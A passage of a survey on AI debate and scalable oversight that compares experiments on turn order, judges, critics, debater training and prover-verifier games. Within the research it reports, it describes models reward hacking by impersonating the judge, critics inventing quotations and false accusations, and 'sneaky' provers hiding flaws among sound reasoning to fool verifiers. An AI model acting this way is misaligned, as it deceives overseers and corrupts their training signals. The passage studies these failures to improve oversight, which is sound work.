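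Letting judges decide when to stop saved time but may have caused mistakes. In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after changing their minds. These percentages come from only about two dozen wrong verdicts, and judges may also have stopped early in easy debates that they got right. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

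### Judging along the way or only at the end

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) comes closest among these experiments to a controlled test of staged judgement. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. For each statement, the system generated 16 versions and chose the one that a model acting as judge rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds with simultaneous turns, and judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

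In static debates, a judge read the finished transcript and gave one verdict. In interactive debates, the judge could comment or ask questions after each of the first two rounds, and both debaters saw what the judge wrote. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with the others and explained their answers. The main test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements across static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues rotated the questions so that different judges saw the same question in different formats.

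Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. They were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected judges to use their questions to steer debates towards whatever they were unsure about. But with roughly 240 judgements per format, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five or six percentage points.

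The judges' mistakes may explain why questions didn't help more. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotes badly. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which better quotes to ask for. Debaters' failure to answer a judge's question contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts.

Static judging was also more convenient because Khan and colleagues could prepare the whole transcript beforehand, whereas interactive judges typically waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. Across all formats, judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each.

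Judges in these debates were slightly underconfident. When Khan and colleagues discarded static-debate verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% sure, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were correct. A developer could use such a threshold to decide which questions need more scrutiny.

Adding judges helped more than letting one judge ask questions. Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident judges, and debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six judges who were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach 98.6% by simple majority, so these judges seem to have shared few mistakes. But each judge saw a newly generated debate, so pooling also evened out the debaters' good and bad performances. The gain might be smaller if all six judges read the same transcript,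 or if the question played on a common misconception.

All the debates in the main test had three rounds. Khan and colleagues considered this the minimum for debaters to state a case, criticise the other side's and defend their own. In a survey of 16 judges during earlier trials, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. The survey did not measure whether more rounds would have made judges more accurate.

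### What else changed besides the order

The order of turns was only one of many differences between these experiments:

| Experiment | Order of arguments | Judge's access to the story | Judge's questions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single arguments | Written independently | 90 seconds | None | One stage |
| Arguments and rebuttals | Rebuttals after arguments | Up to five minutes | None | Two stages |
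| Debate-team members and GPT-4 | Separate openings, then turns | Quotes only | Every round | Until the judge stopped |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Simultaneous in every round | Quotes only | In interactive debates only | Three rounds |

Debate didn't help when debaters replied once or not at all, but it beat human consultancy by ten points when they could reply for as long as the judge wanted. The extra turns may not explain this difference, because the experiments differed in other ways. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' second experiment were already right about 75% of the time with only the story and quotes, so arguments had less room to improve their accuracy. Parrish and colleagues also compared arguments with the same quotes on their own, while the later experiments compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time. Neither later experiment tested how human judges would do with the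 debaters' quotes alone, so some of debate's advantage may have come from better evidence and not from the exchange of arguments. Michael and colleagues warn that their accuracy figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

The experiments also gave judges different incentives. In their first experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid judges a bonus for each right answer. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour and ranked judges on a leaderboard that penalised long debates. Khan and colleagues also paid by the hour and asked judges to report their confidence accurately.

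Across the AI debates, judges seem to do better when debaters write simultaneously. They were right 78% of the time when copies of GPT-4 took turns after their openings, and 88% of the time when copies of GPT-4-Turbo wrote simultaneously. The newer model can't fully explain the gap, because Khan and colleagues used the older one without optimisation in their first trial, and static debate was at least 86% accurate in all their trials with GPT-4 models. Static debate was less accurate in a separate trial with weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. But Khan and colleagues also used different prompts, trained and selected their judges differently, and fixed the number of rounds. The 78% figure also comes from only 87 debates, so its margin of error is about nine points either way.

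Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, and in these debate beat consultancy by ten points, both with skilled human debaters and with optimised AI ones. Those judges had no prior opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, about which many already had opinions. These judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

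*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares consultancy and two kinds of debate with two kinds of group discussion. In one kind of discussion, two to four people deliberate with a neutral coordinator. In the other, one person deliberates with two language models over three turns. The five formats differ in who takes part and what they discuss, but not in which debater speaks first.

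An experiment that isolated the order of turns would need nearly 700 debates in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 90%. From February to August 2023, Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates between people.

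## Experiments with language models as debaters and judges

Language models can produce thousands of debates quickly, so researchers can change the order of turns while keeping the debaters, questions and judges the same. Kenton and colleagues ran the most direct test of turn order, in experiments that took about five million model calls.

### The same debates in a different order

The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read. In five, which covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was lower ability. The ninth used questions with images. Debates lasted three rounds, and debaters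 had up to 150 words per turn.

When the debaters took turns, Bob spoke second, so he could answer Alice's final argument but she couldn't answer his. Kenton and colleagues still found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous turns, and concluded that Bob's possible advantage was unimportant.

The test could have missed a modest difference between the two formats. It divided the results by kind of task into 384 questions with articles, 640 without and 128 with images. If judges are right about 75% of the time, the margins of error for the difference in accuracy are roughly plus or minus six, five and eleven percentage points, respectively. Asking the same questions in both formats should narrow these margins somewhat.

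Equal accuracy can also hide an advantage for the second speaker, because Bob had the right answer only about half the time. Suppose honest debaters win 85% of debates when they speak second and 75% when they speak first. The judge is then right 80% of the time, the same as if honest debaters won 80% from either position, even though many verdicts depend on who spoke last.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, did find that the judge significantly favoured the second debater when debaters took turns. They used 145 questions with no correct answer, largely moral dilemmas, and measured how often each debater won. Four models debated each other in every pairing, and a weaker model judged. The last argument in a debate goes unanswered, which may matter more when there are no facts to check it against.

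Some of this advantage may have come from the order of the arguments. Model judges often favour an answer because of its position. In simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues cancelled this bias by swapping the order of the arguments. They couldn't do so in sequential debates, because a reply would appear before the argument it answered. The choice of sides may have mattered too. In sequential debates, one model chose its side and the other had to take the opposite one. Models tended to choose the side they thought the judge would like, even though they argued more persuasively for what they already believed. If the model that chose also spoke first, the second speaker may often have had the side that was easier for it to argue.

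In both experiments, the researchers prompted the models to debate but did not train them to. When Kenton and colleagues compared turn orders, they also used the first argument each debater produced, whereas in their main experiments they picked the most persuasive of four. A model trained to win might learn to save its best false claim for a final turn, when nobody could answer it.

### Measuring what a liar gains

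Comparing formats by judge accuracy is misleading if the AI systems choose which answer to defend, because a judge who believes whatever a model says will be as accurate as the model. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood.

Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p₂ the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that. The agent score difference is:

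log p₁ − log p₂

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. The trusting judge gives a probability of 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero and the system gains nothing by being honest.

For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version that avoids infinite scores and simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₂), which ranges from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 school maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge didn't.

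| Format | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, sequential | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Debate, simultaneous | 1.383 | 1.423 |
| Consultancy, consultant starts | 0.348 | 0.327 |
| Consultancy, judge starts | 0.367 | 0.283 |

The judge scored 1.235 with no help and 1.229 after reading a single argument for one side. Neither the order nor the number of turns significantly affected debate scores. The gap between p₁ and p₂ was 71 percentage points for the highest debate score and 68 for the lowest, a small difference for 100 easy questions. In consultancy, where the judge talks to a single adviser, the gap was only 14 to 18 points, so the judge was almost as likely to believe a false answer as a true one.

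The new measure matters less when the experimenter assigns sides by tossing a coin, because 2(p₁ − p₂) is then just a rescaled version of the average probability that the judge gives to the true answer. It matters more when models choose their own side, because a format gets no credit for honesty the models already had. But the researchers still have to tell a model to lie and assume that it lies about as well as a dishonest system would. They also suggest looking at the worst cases, since a rare but serious failure may barely change the average.

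### Longer debates

Khan and colleagues ran their debates about science-fiction stories with model judges as well as human ones. When GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, the judge was right 76% of the time after a three-round simultaneous debate, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. A judge that could read the whole story was right about 93% of the time.

Extending the debates to as many as six rounds didn't help. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, fell significantly after the second. Letting a model ask the debaters questions between rounds also lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In a one-round simultaneous debate, neither side can respond to the other, so model judges in these experiments did about as well with two separate statements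 as with a full exchange.

In the story debates, the quotes seem to have been more useful than the arguments. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotes than when they also saw the arguments. A debater can present its best quotes in the first round, which leaves little to add in later rounds.

Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Another round of debate can't help a judge that doesn't understand a correct objection.

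Better debaters helped judges more than longer debates did. Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, while making consultants more persuasive made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters, mainly on tasks with an article. On tasks without one, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

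### One criticism and no replies

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests newer models on tasks where no information is hidden from the judge. In debate, one model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem, and a second, the critic, decides whether it is correct. The two then write two rounds of speeches, writing simultaneously in each, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

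The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which rewards recognising both right and wrong solutions. For solutions that are right, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × (right solutions accepted) ÷ (all solutions accepted + all right solutions)

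The score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, with "rejected" in place of "accepted" and "wrong" in place of "right". Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

Macro-F1 heavily penalises a judge that accepts every solution. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

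Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five pairings. The gains are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
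| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy.

Macro-F1 could exaggerate debate's advantage, since it favours judges that divide their verdicts more evenly, even if they are guessing. When half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts at random half the time scores 0.50, while one that accepts at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40. But the same three pairings also improved in plain accuracy, by 7 to 11 points. The first two improved mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, which is especially useful in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

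Removing the speeches after the critic's first assessment made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the speeches 94% to 99% of the time. Excluding the original solution, removing the speeches cut the cost from $0.49 to $0.13 per puzzle with the Gemini models, from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle with the Claude models, and from $0.059 to $0.021 per programming problem with the larger Qwen models. The shorter format also cost less than consultancy because it needed no speeches.

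The shorter format still has one sequential step, because the critic reads the solution before assessing it. This step seems to matter, since a second model was more useful for checking the first one's work than for producing its own. In a preliminary test with the larger Qwen models, two consultants each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's work. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.72, about the same as with one consultant, compared with 0.83 in debate. With the smaller Qwen models, the second consultant made the judge worse.

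### When a critic helps

According to the researchers, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

One programming problem that met both conditions was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which certain sizes add up to a given total. For n points, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program treated any total of at least n as possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a new case with three points, where the smallest total is 5, and found that the program would accept a total of 3.

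A gpt-oss judge failed the second condition on a different problem. The critic correctly warned that the program gave the wrong answer for an input of zero. The judge replied that the program handled zero as a special case, but it did not. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, this judge checked the solution for itself only 16% to 31% of the time with a critic, compared with 67% to 82% without one. In the three successful pairings, judges checked at least 78% of the time in every format.

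These conditions are a plausible explanation based on only five pairings. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each matters. A language model decided whether a judge had checked the solution, and no person checked its ratings.

A critic also adds less when the judge is stronger. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler instructions, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Performance in debate hardly changed, but the stronger judge could find more of the errors without a critic.

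One objection is that this format is a grader with extra scaffolding rather than adversarial debate, because the critic can agree with the proposer and neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The researchers accept that the format isn't adversarial. They chose it because making a model argue for a false answer gives an unfairly weak version of consultancy, and they plan to train models under both adversarial and non-adversarial rules.

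The objection matters for the result about rebuttals because critics agreed with the proposer in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the debates, which left the two models little to argue about. Rebuttals might matter more between opponents trained to win. In the three successful pairings, the judge was about as good as the critic at identifying right and wrong solutions, within three points of macro-F1. A developer using this format would therefore depend heavily on the critic being honest, and the experiment didn't include any critics that were trying to mislead the judge.

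### Letting the models settle it

The two models could instead try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on difficult exam questions for which two models independently chose different answers, exactly one of them correct. In each turn, each model reads the other's previous argument, identifies the main point in dispute, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives a verdict.

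Jiang and colleagues compared this with a five-turn debate in which neither model could change its answer, and with five-turn arguments that each model wrote without seeing the other side. The figures below are judge accuracy, averaged over two judges and three sets of questions.

| Format | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
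| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Settling the disagreement | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

On average, settling the disagreement beat debate by almost 13 points, and independent arguments beat it by nearly eight. But debate was a weak baseline, since choosing between the two models' answers at random would have been right half the time. Compared with independent arguments, letting the models respond to each other helped only when they could change their minds, and only with the second pair. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge did better with independent arguments. Always accepting the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly more often than any of the formats, though a judge wouldn't normally know which model to trust.

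The benefit also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as the arguing models, Jiang and colleagues added a stronger judge and ranked the three judges by how well they answered each set of questions alone. Compared with debate, having the models settle their disagreement raised the accuracy of the lowest-ranked judges by 6.3 points and lowered that of judges in the two higher ranks by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The stronger judges were apparently better at learning from the disagreement, which is lost once the models agree.

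The judge has little to do in this format. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge that accepts every agreement gives two models no reason to agree on the truth. The same is true of the trusting judge whose agent score difference is zero. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They also left out questions on which both models started with the same wrong answer and so had no disagreement to settle.

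### Voting and swapping the order

The simplest alternative to an exchange is to collect several answers independently and take the most common one. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which found that debate was no better than a majority vote on reasoning tasks when both used the same number of model responses. This was a different kind of debate, in which models discuss a question and revise their answers without a separate judge. The comparison still matters for speed, because models can produce all the votes at once, whereas each round of discussion can start only after the previous one ends.

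Majority voting makes a model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, a majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. For a question it gets right 40% of the time, that figure is 32%.

A judge can also vote several times on a finished debate. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%. More votes brought no further improvement. If the three verdicts had been independent, accuracy would have risen to about 89%, so the judge must often have repeated the same mistake. Voting on consultancies reduced accuracy by up to half a point, since extra votes can't correct a judge that a persuasive adviser has already misled.

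Model judges can favour an answer because of where it appears, which is called position bias. Khan and colleagues found this bias in all their model judges, most strongly in GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it then reversed when the answers were swapped. To address the bias, Khan and colleagues had model judges give a second verdict on every debate with the answers swapped, which doubled the number of verdicts needed.

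Kenton and colleagues tested whether it was worth generating a second debate for each question with the answers in reverse order. Using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy and only slightly reduced the variation in results, so they concluded that randomizing the answer order was enough.

That is reasonable for measuring average accuracy, but judging each debate a second time with the answers swapped can help when individual verdicts matter. Suppose a judge decides 80 of 100 debates on their merits, getting 70 right, and in the other 20 picks whichever answer comes first. With a random order, the judge will be right about 80% of the time. Using both orders won't raise that average, but it will reveal the 20 debates in which the verdict changes. A developer could set those aside, and 87.5% of the remaining verdicts would be right.

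Checking whether the order of arguments affects the judge's verdict is easier with simultaneous turns. Neither argument in a round answers the other, so the judge can reread the same debate with each round's arguments swapped. With sequential turns, the debaters have to hold a new debate in the opposite order, and a different verdict could then be due to the new arguments instead of the order.

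## Training on one final verdict or on a verdict for each step

In most experiments with language models so far, researchers prompted the models to debate but did not train them to win. Because training makes high-scoring answers more likely, a weakness in the judge that hardly affects a test can come to dominate training. Suppose a judge accepts any solution containing the words "as the examiner has confirmed", and an untrained model writes them in one solution out of 10,000. A test on 1,000 solutions would probably miss the problem. In training, though, every solution with those words gets full marks, so the model writes them more and more often.

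Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw a similar result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a Google model on competition-style maths problems and rewarded its solutions solely on the verdict of a smaller model acting as judge. The model began adding remarks that impersonated the judge, doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, a pattern called reward hacking.

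Training can also make a format more useful than it looks in tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no measurable benefit from rebuttals between prompted models but did not test rebuttals in training. A debater that has learned to expect a rebuttal may stop making claims that its opponent can easily refute. The rebuttal would then improve the first speech, even if the judge learned nothing from it.

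### What a learner can tell from a verdict

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A judge who looks only at the answer rewards the mistake. The same judge gives no credit to a student who gets nine steps right and slips in the tenth, and doesn't show the student where the slip was. Training on final verdicts can still separate good steps from bad ones, because good steps appear more often in successful solutions, but this may take a great many attempts.

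A verdict on each step shows where the error is, but a ten-step solution needs ten judgements instead of one. In maths the difference in human effort can be even larger, because a program can check a final answer against an answer key, while a person has to read the steps. Step verdicts also create new ways for a model to raise its score without improving its solution. A step can look right without helping to solve the problem, and if every correct step earns a point, a model can double its score by padding a ten-line solution with ten lines that restate the question.

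Researchers can also estimate a step's value from final verdicts alone, by finishing the same piece of work in several ways. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did this with two-turn debates. At each of a debater's turns, the system wrote two versions of the speech and continued the debate from both. This produced four finished debates, two from each opening speech, and the judge gave a verdict on each.

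Suppose the judge's confidence in this debater is 80% and 60% in the two debates with the first opening, and 50% and 30% in the two with the second. The first opening averages 70% confidence and the second 40%, so training favours the first. The same four verdicts also show which follow-up worked better after each opening, so they give three comparisons between speeches even though the judge never rated a speech by itself. But the number of verdicts needed doubles with every extra turn.

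Kenton and colleagues keep the number of debates from doubling as turns are added. For each training example, their system picks one turn at random, writes several versions of only that turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. The model therefore learns from one turn at a time.

### Debate trained on the final verdict

In the earliest debate experiment with AI players, the game with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained only the judge, a small neural network that learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. They then froze the judge and let the two untrained debaters search for good moves, simulating 10,000 continuations before each one. The results suggest what debaters might do after very thorough training against a judge that never changes.

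The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 48.2% of the time when it saw four. In debates where the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

The remaining errors show how search finds a judge's weak points. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread over many pairs of digits. In the debates, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only bright pixels, which left an honest player no way to show a dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke. The experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it doesn't show how much the opponent contributed. A single player choosing pixels to support its own answer might also have helped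 the judge.

Training language models to debate was harder. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt at the AI company Anthropic that did not significantly increase judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report a significant increase. They used the same collection of reading questions as the experiments with human judges, and again the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater wrote an opening without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta.

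The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues first trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time even though the consultant was right only half the time, so consultancy would have been too easy to beat.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the same model from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over the same period, although neither the debaters' rewards nor the judge's training used the right answers to these debates. Trained consultants persuaded the judge about half the time, up from 36% before training, but the judge was no more accurate with them than with untrained consultants.

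Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy on 433 questions to find out where debate's advantage came from. The figures are averages over models from different stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Two consultancies, judged separately | Speeches for each answer in turn, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
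| Two consultancies, judged together | Speeches for both answers, written without seeing the other side | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Most of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate came from hearing both sides. The gap between debate and hearing both sides without replies was only two points. Even that difference may not come from the replies, because the consultants had trained without an opponent and so learned different habits. In a further test, the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-turn debates.

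The opponent seems to have mattered more for what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this figure varied so much that it is barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in the final consultant's second speech were repeated from its first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

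### Adding a critic, then a reply

Kenton and colleagues test a more sequential format in their maths experiments. One copy of the model writes a solution. In debate training, a second copy reads it and writes a critique, and the judge then decides whether the final answer is right. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training in both roles updates the same model, while the judge stays fixed.

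| Reward during training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer against a key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's feedback and training on the answer key. That gain of two points is modest, but the critic's effect later in training matters more. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining as the model learned to fool the judge. This is valuable on tasks without an answer key, where a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training. Accuracy took longer to peak with the critic because only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

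Letting the solver answer the critique made no difference with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, adding a critique to the solution improved results, and adding a rebuttal improved them further. The rebuttal brought final accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and a critique. Rebuttals can therefore matter in training, at least when the judge has to rely on what the debaters tell it.

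With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. The solver resorted to capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, and the solver's first solutions improved.

Even with the standard judge, the format needed a word limit on critiques. In early trials without one, critiques grew long and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless some rule restrains them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by another team in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious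 objections.

A critic that read the solution and kept adapting to it protected the judge, but two simpler alternatives failed. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions that the solver had written separately. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that read a single solution, since the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. The second used a critic that didn't train alongside the solver, which in preliminary tests worked no better than having no critic.

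There may be a limit to how much such an opponent can teach the judge. When the researchers rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could often tell whether a solution was right without being able to convince the judge.

### Training the verifier and the prover in turn

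In all the training described so far, the judge stays the same while the debaters look for its weaknesses. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, instead retrained the judge between rounds. They wanted solutions to be legible, meaning easy for a reader to check. They had found that rewarding a model only for right answers to school maths problems made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable. People with 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those the model wrote before training.

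In the first phase of each round, a small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from all earlier rounds. In the second, researchers freeze the verifier and train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but these should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The verifier goes first because the game theory suggests that a verifier that commits first can require solutions it is able to check. Both models restart from their original state each round, so only the growing collection of solutions carries over.

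The reward that worked best puts persuasion before correctness. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. The prover's reward is:

- v, if v is above zero and the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −v, if v is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if v is zero or below

A reward that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

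Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people checked its solutions about as well as those of the original model. Although no person took part in the training, legibility to a small model carried over to people, at least for school mathematics. Training worked when the verifier was about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by the computation used to train it, but became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read.

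The sneaky solutions also show a danger of averaging step verdicts. When GPT-4 rated short portions of these solutions, the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest rating stayed very low. The prover had learned to surround a single flaw with sound reasoning, so a reward that averaged the steps would have risen even though every solution was wrong.

Training for legibility lowered accuracy, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy in the 2024 result at about 60% for the legible prover and 80% for a model trained only to get answers right. They argue that the earlier method trained one model both to solve problems and to make its solutions easy to check, and they split these jobs into stages. Researchers first train a solver only to get answers right. They then freeze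 it and train a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them, without changing the answers. As in the earlier method, a sneaky version is trained to make wrong answers convincing.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained the 2024 way | 22.3% |

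The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check. They also say that the older method's poor result in their experiment may also be due to its prover having no chance to reason privately before writing its solution. If so, letting the prover reason privately might remove much of the tax without a second model.

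The translator also has to defend the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of all answers here. The arrangement is safe only if the verifier rejects these answers however well the translator presents them. Both versions need problems with known answers to train the verifier, so neither can be trained on the tasks that scalable oversight is ultimately meant for.

### Judging each step in mathematics

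Kirchner and colleagues judged correctness only by final answers. Other researchers have paid people to judge individual steps. The two approaches are easiest to compare in mathematics.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as few wrong answers as feedback on steps and needed fewer labels, so a developer who measured only final answers would have seen little reason to collect step labels. But getting sound steps as well as right answers required either step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. The paper's best method left reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier result.

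Step feedback also produced better answers on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers checked each solution in order and stopped at the first mistake, so they spent no time on steps that depended on an error.

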